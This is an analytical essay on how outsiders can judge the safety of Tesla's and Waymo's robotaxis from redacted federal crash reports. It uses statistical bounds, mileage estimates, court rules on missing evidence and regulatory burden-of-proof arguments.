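In February, Reeves had concluded that outsiders couldn't tell how safe Tesla's robotaxis were, only that Waymo's were much safer. In May he judged Tesla's software to be at least as safe as human drivers, though still behind Waymo. He limited this judgment to recent cars running version 14 or later of FSD, and said there still wasn't enough data to be sure.

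The narratives were only part of his reason. By then he owned a Tesla, which had driven him thousands of miles without his having to intervene for safety. He had also given weight to the lack of serious failures in videos that other owners posted. He wrote that he considered it safe to take his eyes off the road while FSD was driving, although the law still requires him to watch it. The narratives can't support that view, because a safety monitor was on board in all 17 crashes and the reports don't show how many other crashes the monitors prevented.

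### What the redactions had hidden about remote operators

The two remote-operator crashes were the most important thing the redactions had concealed. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and failed to move on, so its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it into the fence at 8 mph, and someone suffered a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over and hit the barricade at 9 mph.

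Before the release, AGI Friday had assumed that Tesla wasn't using remote operators. The visible fields showed only that a robotaxi had hit a fixed object, so a reader would naturally have blamed the software. The redaction made the software look worse than it was and hid a risk in how Tesla ran the service.

A third such crash followed in May 2026, when a remote operator trying to get a robotaxi out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is necessarily true because the reports include only crashes. Tesla doesn't publish how often remote operators take over, so the three crashes could come from ten interventions or ten thousand.

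The readable narratives also suggest that the software may have a problem with chains. A Dallas robotaxi in the same batch of reports turned into a parking lot and hit a thin metal chain at 5 mph, eight months after the Austin car had done almost exactly that. With the narratives redacted, both crashes would have appeared only as low-speed contacts with fixed objects, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have known that both involved chains.

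### Which secrets come out

Tesla wrote the 17 narratives and chose when to release them, so it might have kept them redacted if most had described its software failing. Readers also have no video to check them against. Cruise's first report to NHTSA shows how much an accurate narrative can leave out. Tesla's narratives show no sign of an omission that serious, but in one report from June 2026, the narrative describes the robotaxi as stopped when an SUV reversed into it, while another field lists the robotaxi as backing up.

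The other three cases probably make withheld data look worse than they usually are. In two, the data came out through lawsuits, and people rarely pay lawyers for years to obtain data they expect to be dull. In the third, regulators pursued Cruise because they believed it had misled them. Suppose companies withhold 100 sets of data, 30 of which look bad. If half of the bad sets and a tenth of the others eventually come out, the public will see 15 bad sets and 7 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the sets that came out would then look bad, compared with 30% of all the sets withheld.

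Tesla released 17 accounts of robotaxi crashes, most of them minor, but it still redacts its driver-assistance reports, which are by far the largest set of withheld narratives and include some about fatal crashes. The driver-assistance crashes involved ordinary owners, often at much higher speeds, so the robotaxi accounts are a poor guide to what the redacted reports contain. But now that Tesla has published descriptions of what its robotaxis hit and how, it will find it harder to defend secrecy by arguing that a description of a crash is in itself a trade secret.

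## How can a safety claim be tested without the company's full data?

People who can't see a dataset can often work out the best and worst results it could contain, and sometimes that range is enough to test a claim.

### Best and worst cases

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing data without guessing what they contain. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest answers the missing data could produce, then reports the range between them.

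In February 2026, for example, the visible fields for Tesla's first nine robotaxi crashes showed that the robotaxi had hit a fixed object in two of them. If Tesla was to blame for those two and blame for the other seven was unknown, it was to blame for at least two crashes and at most nine. If a stationary car is never to blame, the three crashes in which the robotaxi had stopped can be excluded, which lowers the maximum to six (the narratives later pointed to Tesla being to blame for three). Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility". The assumption used here can be wrong, because a stationary car can be to blame if, for instance, it has just braked hard for no reason.

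The number missing from a crash rate is usually the mileage. AGI Friday used two mileage figures for the nine crashes, which gave one crash per 15,000 miles or one per 51,000.

Chance adds more uncertainty, because nine is a small number. The same cars could have driven just as well and had six crashes, or 13. Statisticians usually model crashes with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that they happen independently at a steady average rate. The 95% interval for nine crashes runs from about 4 to 17. If the true average for that distance were 17.1 crashes, the chance of nine or fewer would be only 2.5%, and if it were 4.1, the chance of nine or more would also be 2.5%. Dividing the lower mileage by 17.1 and the higher one by 4.1 gives a range from one crash per 8,000 miles to one per 111,000.

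| Assumption about the mileage | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's published total includes California | 135,562 | 15,000 | 8,000 to 33,000 |
| The crowdsourced Austin figure is right | 456,099 | 51,000 | 27,000 to 111,000 |
| As above, but half the miles had someone in the driver's seat | 228,050 | 25,000 | 13,000 to 55,000 |
| Electrek's reading of Tesla's chart is right | 500,000 | 56,000 | 29,000 to 122,000 |

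Reeves later dropped the assumption behind the first row, which raises the bottom of the range from 8,000 miles to 27,000. Using Electrek's figure of about 500,000 miles, read from a chart in Tesla's earnings report, gives a similar result.

The third row leaves out miles with someone in the driver's seat. Reeves believed that most rides had an empty driver's seat. But Tesla used drivers for trips involving highways, and those trips tend to be longer, so they could make up a larger share of the miles than of the rides. The top of the range is also uncertain, because Tesla's mileage omits unpaid trips. If the cars drove one unpaid mile for every two paid miles, the top of the range in the second row would rise from 111,000 to about 166,000.

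Even with a range this wide, Tesla's robotaxis very probably had more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's driverless cars. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had one federally reportable crash per 134,000 miles, at a time when companies had to report more minor contacts than Tesla does now. The middle estimate for Tesla is one per 51,000 miles, which would reach Waymo's figure only if Tesla's unpaid miles were more than one and a half times its paid ones. The range can't be used to compare the robotaxis with human drivers, who don't report minor contacts.

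### What does "zero notable incidents" mean?

Tesla made a much more favorable claim on its earnings call of July 22, 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software, told investors that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in all, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, so someone from Tesla was in the car for about 85% of the paid miles.

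The true incident rate could be fairly high even if no incidents have been recorded. The rule of three estimates the upper limit. If no incidents occur in n miles, the true rate could be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the Poisson distribution. If a distance produces m incidents on average, the chance of having none is e^−m, which falls to 5% when m is about 3. So 380,000 miles without an incident are compatible with a rate of up to one per 127,000 miles.

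The rule also applies to personal experience. If 5,000 trouble-free miles helped persuade Reeves to trust FSD, he might still need to intervene as often as once every 1,700 miles.

But the rule doesn't work for a record chosen because it is long. In January 2026, AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* put the longest known run without a safety intervention at about 13,000 miles. Suppose 1,000 owners each need to intervene every 2,000 miles on average. The luckiest will typically go about 15,000 miles before the first intervention. A 13,000-mile record is therefore compatible with software that requires an intervention every 2,000 miles on average.

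A limit on the rate of notable incidents also means little until Tesla defines "notable". In April, Elluswamy claimed "zero incidents" for the unsupervised cars and said federal filings confirmed it, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). The word "notable" had appeared by July. Between April and July, Tesla reported the Dallas car that drove into a chain, the Houston car that a remote operator drove into a tree stump, and two Austin crashes in which another vehicle reversed into the robotaxi. The next month's filings added two more crashes, which Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, describes as human drivers hitting stationary unsupervised cars.

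In the fuller quotation given by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Elluswamy told investors that any reports were of other vehicles "impacting us when we were stationary". That is wrong if the car in either Dallas or Houston had no monitor on board. If both had one, those crashes fall outside the 380,000 miles and the statement may be right. Electrek's account of the filings doesn't make clear whether they did. The unsupervised cars had between two and six reportable crashes in these filings, depending on how many of the four earlier crashes involved a car without a monitor. That is a rate of between one per 190,000 miles and one per 63,000 miles.

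So the claim is false if "notable" means anything Tesla has to report. The table uses the figures for human drivers from earlier sections to show how impressive the claim would be under three narrower meanings.

| Possible meaning of "notable" | Average human total in 380,000 miles | Chance that average human driving produces none |
|---|---|---|
| A fatal crash | 0.007 | 99% |
| A crash after which a vehicle needs towing | 0.6 | 56% |
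| A crash that reaches the police (Austin) | 1.3 | 27% |

Almost any driver would go 380,000 miles without a fatal crash, so doing so is no achievement. Avoiding every crash that would normally be reported to the police would be modest evidence of safety. But Elluswamy seems to have left out crashes caused by others, so the human figure must leave them out too. If other drivers cause half of those crashes, the human average falls to about 0.7 crashes over that distance, and an average driver has a 52% chance of having none. Tesla could make a future count of zero stronger evidence by defining now which crashes count and applying that definition to the next million miles.

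### Checking one mileage claim against another

On December 2, 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari couldn't tell whether the total included supervised trips or test drives.

Tesla's earlier figures provide a partial check. Electrek reported an unsupervised total of 380,000 miles in late July and 1 million about six weeks later. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* for the Chinese news site Tencent, reported nearly 2 million by the end of September. Both increases imply growth of somewhat under 20% a week. At 20% a week, 2 million becomes 10 million in nine weeks, almost exactly the time between the end of September and the announcement, so all 10 million miles could be unsupervised.

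Tesla's announced total may include supervised miles. The company had about 2.1 million supervised paid miles by July and had been adding fewer than a million a quarter. If the total includes those, the unsupervised part is probably still more than 6 million. If it also includes test drives, outsiders can't put a useful minimum on the unsupervised miles. Either way, Tesla published no crash count alongside the mileage, so the announcement doesn't show whether the cars are safe.

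### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016; abstract in Schneier, *AI vs. Human Drivers*) that driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Test fleets of the time would have taken decades or even centuries to drive that far.

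Human-driven cars are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive at least three times that distance, 168 million miles, without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. Even a fleet with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, because it would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance.

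A fairer test allows some crashes and compares the totals. A fleet with half the human rate needs about 1.1 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing. A fleet that is only 20% safer needs about 8 billion, because a small difference is harder to distinguish from luck. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. At 4 million miles a week, it would take about four more years to reach 1.1 billion, and its software would have changed many times by then.

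Tesla already has enough miles on FSD (Supervised) for a count of fatal crashes to be informative, even though the count would measure the software and the human driver together. The total was close to 10 billion miles in April, according to Tesla North, and average cars would be in about 180 fatal crashes over that distance. Tesla publishes collision rates based on billions of miles but no count of fatal crashes, and it can't justify the omission by citing a small sample.

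### Matching redacted reports to the news

Electrek has been trying to fill part of this gap. Lambert matches the visible fields in Tesla's driver-assistance reports to local news as follows:

1. Convert the time in the federal report from UTC, the international standard, to local time, and compare it with the time that police gave.
2. Confirm that the city, the vehicle and the fatal outcome match.
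3. Check that no other crash that month fits.
4. Ask the police for their records, including whether Tesla gave them raw data or only its own interpretation.

One report, for example, described a fatal crash near Pattonsburg, Missouri, at 20:03 UTC, or about 3 p.m. local time. State troopers were at the scene of a crash on Interstate 35 at about that time, and Electrek found no other fatal Tesla crash on that stretch of road that month. The federal report gives the month but not the date, so the matching time of day makes a coincidence less likely. If a stretch of road averages one fatal crash a year, the chance of a second, unrelated one in the same month is about 8%, but the chance of one in the same month and at the same hour of the day is about 0.3%.

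Some matches are less secure. A motorcyclist died in a collision in Moraine, Ohio, but every local outlet called the other vehicle "a sedan", so Electrek made the match without a news report that a Tesla was involved. Another case came close to a successful prediction. Electrek had noticed that a fatal Tesla crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data, and a matching report appeared in the next release.

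By October 15, 2026, Lambert had confirmed nine fatal crashes that the public had known only as ordinary accidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported more in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The matches can reveal patterns that are hidden when redacted reports are read separately. In October 2025, two 2020 Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both drivers died, and Tesla had verified that driver assistance was engaged in both cases.

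That is a good reason for NHTSA to look for a shared fault, but it doesn't establish one. The software might have stopped the cars for no reason or because the drivers were no longer responding. The redacted narratives might show which. A match doesn't show that the software caused the crash, since the system need only have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

The nine matched crashes can prove that certain crashes happened, but they are also too unusual a sample to show how often such crashes happen. They make up about 0.2% of Tesla's nearly 4,000 driver-assistance reports. Lambert looks for deaths, and can find only those that made the news and aren't easily confused with another crash. Tesla also influences the sample. Lambert complains that it released details of a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, where it could point to the driver overriding the system, but keeps accounts less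 helpful to its case sealed.

The full file is more useful than the matches for testing a safety claim. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In the spring, FSD's total mileage had been growing by roughly 700 million miles a month. Average American cars would have about 12 fatal crashes over that distance, three times as many. But Tesla's own figures imply that manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average car. If the same ratio holds for fatal crashes, they would also have had about four.

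This estimate is very rough. The 95% interval for four crashes runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true rate could be less than a third of the rate for manually driven Teslas or well over twice that rate. The four crashes may include some on Autopilot, whose miles aren't in the 700 million. Some crashes may also be missing from the file because they destroyed the car's transmitter. Still, a record number of crashes in one month is not evidence that FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

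### Rebuilding the mileage

Volunteers have tried to reconstruct the robotaxi fleet in a similar way. Alvarez reports that the Robotaxi Tracker, the source of Reeves's higher mileage figure, listed 190 Tesla vehicles in Austin, Dallas and Houston in August 2026, while Texas had 181 registered. The counts are close, but they aren't fully independent because the tracker also uses the state's registrations.

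However, the size of a fleet is a poor guide to its mileage. Electrek, using June figures from the same tracker, counted only about 26 active cars in those three cities. It emphasized that Houston, with three of them, had already had a crash. One crash can't show that Houston's cars were worse than Austin's, because the 95% interval for the expected number of crashes, given one observed, runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

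Comparisons of raw counts need the same care. Alvarez compares Tesla's two crashes in June with 46 monthly reports from Waymo, plus 22 reports of more serious crashes. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month, so its total is about one report per 250,000 miles. To match that rate with two crashes, Tesla's unsupervised cars would have had to drive half a million miles in June, more than they had driven in their whole history. But this doesn't show that they were worse than Waymo's, because if they drove 150,000 miles that month, cars with Waymo's rate would have had two or more crashes about 12% of the time.

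### Acts that would be costly if the claim were false

A company's actions can be evidence of safety even when its statements aren't. An action is good evidence if a company with an unsafe system would be much less likely to take it, usually because the company would have to pay for the resulting crashes. Removing safety monitors from robotaxis is an obvious candidate.

Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in Austin in January 2026, but very few of them. Teslarati describes an FSD enthusiast who tried 38 times over most of four days to get one and failed. Reeves could find only five such rides and suspected a publicity stunt. At that scale, a company with unsafe cars could probably do the same without a serious crash. Suppose its cars would have a serious crash every 50,000 miles. If they drive 10,000 miles without monitors, there is an 82% chance that they have no serious crash and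 the company gets good publicity. Over 2 million miles, they would have about 40. The first few rides without monitors were therefore weak evidence of safety, much weaker than the millions of miles driven since then.

Driving without monitors also produces crash data that outsiders can use. In January, Reeves listed three possibilities he considered at least plausible, including that unsupervised FSD would crash about every 13,000 miles. At that rate, the 380,000 unsupervised miles would have led to about 29 crashes, several times more than the two to six in Tesla's filings. So that possibility is no longer plausible for those cars on those routes, unless remote staff were preventing most of the crashes. The routes may have been easy, since Electrek noted in July that Tesla wasn't yet using faster roads without a monitor on board.

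Reeves had also said in advance what would change his mind. He wanted to see private owners nap in their Teslas with no more than one death per 100 million miles. He would also be impressed if owners' reports suggested that FSD could go 100,000 miles between interventions. Setting such tests early helps stop a skeptic from raising the standard each time the company meets it. The first test is very demanding, though. By the rule of three, showing a death rate that low would take 300 million miles of napping without a death.

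Accepting liability would be another costly act. Suppose Tesla promised to pay for major collisions on FSD, each collision cost $50,000, and each subscriber drove 10,000 miles a year on FSD. There were 1.74 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏. If FSD goes 5.3 million miles between major collisions, as Tesla reported in February, the promise would cost about $94 per car per year, or $160 million in total. If FSD is no better than the American average, it would cost about $1.3 billion. A company that believed its own figure would expect to pay much less than one that didn't.

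Tesla makes no such promise, but a safe company could have good reasons to refuse. It would have to pay for its customers' mistakes as well as its own, and drivers who knew it would pay might watch the road less carefully. Robotaxis have no customer at the wheel to blame, so Tesla takes on more of the risk by expanding the service.

When a company risks money on the safety of its cars, it shows only that it believes they are safe, however much it risks. Cruise, for example, sent out cars with nobody in them, presumably because it thought they were safe, and one of them dragged a pedestrian.

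### Checks by people who can see more

Insurance claims come from people who want compensation, so a company can't hide them by redacting a report. That makes claims a useful check on Waymo, which had far fewer of them per mile than human drivers. But Waymo supplied the mileage, and its study provides little evidence about deaths.

Insurers have a harder time judging FSD, because a claim is for a car and doesn't necessarily show whether the software was on. Suppose owners use FSD for 40% of their miles and it halves the crash rate. If crashes would otherwise be spread evenly across all miles, total claims fall by 20%. But if owners use FSD mostly on easy roads, where they would have had only a fifth of their crashes, claims fall by 10%. A careful study could easily miss a benefit of that size, or credit the software with a benefit that came from cautious owners.

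Outside auditors can examine the confidential data directly. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA asks questions later. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company had certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel, with answers due by October 30. European countries require approval first. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

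The Dutch approval is some evidence of safety, since an unsafe system would presumably have had more trouble getting it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the regulator would approve an unsafe system. Suppose it approves 90% of safe ones. An initial probability of 0.30 that FSD is unsafe should then fall to about 0.05 if the regulator would approve only 10% of unsafe systems, but only to 0.22 if it would approve 60% of them. The sealed review would help more than any other document in choosing between those two rates. By October, FSD was available in nine EU countries, but if the others relied on the Dutch review, their approvals add little evidence.

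A much smaller audit could test Tesla's redacted crash reports without publishing any of them. An auditor could draw 60 of the nearly 4,000 narratives at random and count those in which the software made a mistake. If there were none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 5% for the whole file, or about 200 crashes. If there were 12, the best estimate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 32%. Only these totals would be made public, so competitors would learn nothing they could copy. The auditor would have to choose the sample and define "mistake" before reading any narratives. NHTSA already has the full text, so it could do the audit without new data from Tesla. The audit wouldn't produce a crash rate or find crashes that Tesla had failed to report.

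Companies can also publish a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One might be that the car can detect a person lying in the road, and another that it stays stopped after a collision until it has established that moving is safe. Outsiders can look for the weakest step without seeing every mile of data. They can also see how doubts add up. If the conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

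A published safety case doesn't prove that the company's evidence is genuine, and it can be convincing while leaving out the hazard that matters. A safety case that addressed only collision avoidance would not have covered Cruise's failure, but a reader could have noticed that the car's behavior after an impact was missing.

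## Should the company that withholds carry the burden of proof?

Audits and safety cases depend on the company's cooperation. If it refuses, a regulator may still have to decide whether to let its cars carry passengers, and a court may have to decide who pays for a crash.

People arguing about Tesla and Waymo often confuse two questions. One is how much a company's silence shows about its cars, which is a matter of evidence. The other is who should lose if nobody ever finds out the facts, which lawyers call the burden of proof. The answers can differ, as they do in a criminal trial when jurors think a defendant is probably guilty but have to acquit because they aren't sure. Similarly, someone could think Tesla's redactions show almost nothing about its cars and still want a regulator to refuse the company a permit until it lifts the redactions.

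### Missing evidence in court

American courts sometimes allow an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it.

The Supreme Court stated the rule for missing witnesses in 1893. If only one side can realistically produce a witness who could clear the matter up, and it doesn't, jurors may presume that the testimony would have gone against it. For example, if a robotaxi company never calls the safety monitor who was on board during a crash, jurors could hold that against the company if nobody else was able to call the monitor. If the injured passenger could have called the monitor just as easily, the monitor's absence counts against neither side. Lawyers can now usually question the other side's employees before trial, so many judges are wary of the rule.

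A party that destroys or loses evidence can face harsher treatment. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about whether carelessness was enough for an adverse inference. An amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled the question for electronic data in December 2015. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, a judge can act under the rule only if all of these are true:

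1. The party should have kept the data because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
2. It lost the data because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them.
3. Nobody can restore the data or replace them from another source.

If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm. That might mean letting jurors hear about the loss or barring the party that lost the data from arguing certain points. The judge needs proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data before presuming that the data were unfavorable, telling jurors that they may or must presume this, or deciding the whole case against that party.

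In a passage quoted by Logikcull, a legal software company, the committee behind the amendment explained why carelessness isn't enough: "Negligent or even grossly negligent behavior does not logically support that inference." A company that destroys files on purpose picks the harmful ones, but a careless loss is about equally likely whether the files are harmful or not. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, as it was for the snapshot that Tesla negligently failed to produce in Benavides v. Tesla.

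### Finding the truth and deterring concealment

When courts penalize a party over missing evidence, they consider what the evidence probably contained, but they also want to protect the other side and discourage people from destroying evidence. The penalty therefore doesn't exactly match how much the party's conduct reveals about the evidence.

In Silvestri v. General Motors (2001), a man sued GM over a crash in a borrowed car but didn't make sure the car was preserved for GM to examine. A federal appeals court held that dismissing his case was justified whatever his intent, because GM had lost its means of defending itself. The court didn't have to conclude that examining the car would have disproved his claim. Rule 37(e) doesn't affect that decision, because it applies only to electronic data.

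Suppose a company deliberately deletes its emails about a crash, but the other side gets copies from a supplier. The deletion is strong evidence that the company thought the emails were damaging. Yet Rule 37(e) provides no penalty, because the emails were not lost (*Rule 37(e)*). Judges have to use other powers to punish the attempt.

Losing the case may not be a large enough penalty to deter a company from destroying evidence. Suppose a company faces a $10 million claim and holds a file that would raise the plaintiff's chance of winning from 40% to 90%. Handing over the file costs the company $9 million on average, while destroying it costs $4 million on average if nobody finds out. If courts catch half of the companies that destroy such files, being caught has to cost $14 million, more than the whole claim, before destroying the file stops being worthwhile. If courts caught fewer companies,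 the penalty would have to be larger, even though the file would be no more damaging.

These rules don't fit a redacted crash narrative very well, because Tesla and NHTSA both still have the text. A court's usual first step is to order the company to hand over the document, so critics who want the public to assume the worst about the redactions are asking for something harsher.

The milder court measures are a better model. A judge can stop a party from arguing a point that the lost data would have tested. Similarly, a regulator with the right powers could stop a company from advertising a crash rate while withholding the crash data behind it. Nobody would have to guess what the withheld data showed.

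### A bet with a default answer

Reeves had to write a rule of this kind for a bet. He ran the market *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) on Manifold, a website where people trade predictions using play money. People betting on YES could win only if Tesla had launched a true Level 4 service by August 31 of that year.

Tesla then launched with safety monitors in the passenger seat, which none of the bettors had expected. Reeves decided provisionally that the cars were not Level 4 if the monitor had to watch the road with a finger on a kill switch, even if the monitor never used it. If the cars would have hit a child who ran into the road without a monitor there to stop them, they needed the monitor even if no child ever ran out. A clean crash record therefore couldn't settle the bet, but Tesla knew what its monitors and remote staff were there to do.

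Reeves preferred to wait for the truth to come out, and said he might settle the market at a probability if it never did. But if Tesla had removed the monitors after August and the role of remote operators was still unclear, the answer would be a "presumed NO" unless Tesla was open about remote operation and disengagements (the occasions when a human takes over) by June 22, 2026, a year after the launch.

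Tesla met part of that condition. AGI Friday concluded from Tesla's letter to Senator Markey that nobody was monitoring the robotaxis remotely in real time, and that remote operators could take control only after a car had stopped. In early June, Tesla said that robotaxis without monitors were available throughout its Austin service area, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision* (2026). But it hadn't published how often people intervened. Its first crash report to list a remote operator as the driver became public in July, about a month after the deadline, when Electrek covered it.

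So by the deadline the rule pointed to NO, whichever way Reeves settled the market. It was still open in May 2026, when traders gave YES a 9% chance. They had ordinary evidence for their doubts. In November 2025, Elon Musk had said that Tesla was "on the cusp" of solving autonomy, which Reeves read as an apparent admission that it hadn't done so by August. According to Tesla's own report for investors, its first driverless tests took place in December. Those statements are evidence about the cars of summer 2025, whereas a missed deadline the following June is hardly any, since publishing everything a day late would not have changed the cars.

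The presumption was useful because it let people collect their winnings. Tesla had nothing at stake in the market, so the rule couldn't pressure it to disclose anything. The rule also cost YES holders little. If a YES share pays 100 when the answer is YES, settling at the market's probability of 9% would have paid them 9 per share, while a presumed NO paid nothing. If traders had thought YES was 60% likely, the same rule would have cost YES holders 60 per share, even though they were probably right.

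### Refusing a permit to a car that is probably safe

A regulator can't settle a permit at a probability, though it can grant a small one. Suppose a company applies to run a large robotaxi fleet for a year, and the regulator puts the probability that its cars are unsafe at 0.30. If they are safe, they will prevent two deaths that human drivers would have caused. If they are unsafe, they will cause six extra deaths. The average effect of granting the permit, in deaths prevented, is

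0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4

The regulator should refuse the permit, even though it thinks the cars are probably safe. With these stakes, it should grant one only if the probability that the cars are unsafe is below 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 0.25.

This calculation doesn't treat the company's silence as evidence. If the company redacts everything under a blanket policy unrelated to safety, the estimate stays at 0.30 and the regulator should still refuse the permit. But the regulator should also tell the company which data would change its decision. If those data would settle the question, the regulator could grant the permit in the 70% of cases where the cars are safe and refuse it in the rest, which would prevent 1.4 deaths on average.

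Silence can also be evidence of danger without justifying a refusal. If the estimate starts at 0.10 and the company's silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it rises to 0.14. That is still below 0.25, so the regulator should grant the permit.

Refusing a permit can also lead to deaths by keeping safe cars off the road, which is easy to forget when a company is evasive. Human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads, according to *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argues that the standard for self-driving cars should be progress, not perfection. If safe cars in the example would prevent ten deaths instead of two, the cutoff for refusing rises from 0.25 to about 0.63. The regulator should then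 grant the permit at 0.30, and even at 0.60, when the cars are probably unsafe.

A limited permit can be better than granting or refusing a full one. With the original stakes, a fleet one-twentieth the size would add 0.02 deaths on average in its first year. If the regulator could tell from the fleet's record by then whether the cars were safe, granting a full permit only to safe cars would prevent 1.4 deaths a year on average from then on. The regulator couldn't learn much about deaths directly from such a small fleet, so it would have to rely on less serious crashes. It would also need the mileage and an account of each crash, or it would learn very little from the trial.

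### Should regulators presume the worst?

Some critics would go further and have regulators treat withheld data as if they were as bad as possible. The best argument for this is that it would make companies publish.

In the earlier example, safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, companies below 0.3 are unsafe, and publishing hurts a company as much as a 0.2 drop in its score. If the public judges silent companies correctly on average, every company below 0.4 stays silent. If a regulator instead announces that it will score every silent company at 0, a company with a score of 0.25 publishes, because it nets 0.05 by publishing and nothing by staying silent. Only companies below 0.2 stay silent, and all of them are unsafe. A score of 0 is still too harsh, since these companies average 0.1, but the announcement has made it more accurate, because silent companies averaged 0.2 before.

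The result is less fair if some companies have better reasons for secrecy than others. Suppose half the companies lose nothing by publishing and the other half lose 0.4, because their secrets are more valuable. Every company in the first half publishes, but those in the second half stay silent if they score below 0.4. A quarter of the silent companies are safe, yet the regulator treats them as the worst on the road. The higher-scoring companies in the second half publish, but they have to give away their secrets.

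One reply is that the company could show its data to the regulator or an auditor in confidence. That removes most of the risk from competitors, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. The public would still have to trust whoever had seen the data. The regulator would need a presumption only for data it doesn't have. NHTSA, for example, can read Tesla's crash narratives, so it doesn't need to presume what they contain.

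A presumption would also have to apply to every company that withholds data. All seven companies in Senator Markey's investigation withheld how often their cars need remote help, so a regulator would have to assume the worst about Waymo's figure as well as Tesla's. Doing so could be a sensible way to get the companies to publish their figures. But that assumption wouldn't justify concluding that Waymo's cars crash often, since good evidence on its crashes suggests they don't.

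A more worrying objection is that companies might collect less data. A company that has never counted its near misses has no count to withhold. Suppose the law made companies publish whatever they counted, and the public expected a score of 0.5 from a company that hadn't counted. Counting would bring no gain on average, like publishing under a policy set in advance, so even a small expense would be a reason not to count. The company would then miss faults that it could have fixed, which is worse than finding them and not disclosing them. Rule 37(e) wouldn't help, because it covers data that a party failed to preserve, not data it never recorded.

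Reeves similarly suspected Tesla of intentionally driving too few robotaxi miles for anyone to tell how safe the cars were, as he wrote in early 2026 in comments on Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* This is hard to believe now that Tesla's robotaxis have driven millions more miles, but it could have been true at the time.

Regulators could answer the objection by specifying what companies have to record. The objection matters little for mileage, because a taxi company could hardly operate without knowing how far its cars had gone. Near misses are harder, because companies could choose a definition that catches few of them. Presuming the worst about every company without data wouldn't solve this, and it would penalize a start-up that had driven 10,000 miles and hidden nothing.

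Finally, a penalty for silence does not address misleading accounts. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA had an unredacted narrative that left out the dragging, so a regulator that checked only for redactions would have found no problem with it.

### Compulsory reports

A legal duty to report would avoid much of this, because companies couldn't lawfully withhold the data and leave outsiders to interpret their silence. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, IIHS wants mandatory mileage reports. It also wants robotaxi crash data to follow the standards of other federal databases, for instance by recording airbag deployments and using established injury scales.

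Waymo told Axios that it supports more robust reporting. It already publishes its mileage, so a rule requiring companies to do so would add little burden for Waymo and would let people compare its rivals with it. Its support would be more impressive if it also published how often its cars receive remote help. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

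A requirement in one place can also lead a company to operate elsewhere. California requires a permit to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and in early 2026 Tesla hadn't applied for one. Reeves guessed that this was because the state demanded more transparency than Tesla would accept. Tesla may also have thought its software wasn't ready. A national rule would at least remove the first reason.

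NHTSA declined in May 2026 to require mileage from every company, but that July it asked Zoox for a lot of other information. Zoox wanted to carry paying passengers in a vehicle with no manual driving controls, which federal vehicle standards don't allow without an exemption. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that NHTSA granted the exemption on July 30 after finding that the vehicle would be as safe overall as one that met the standards. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

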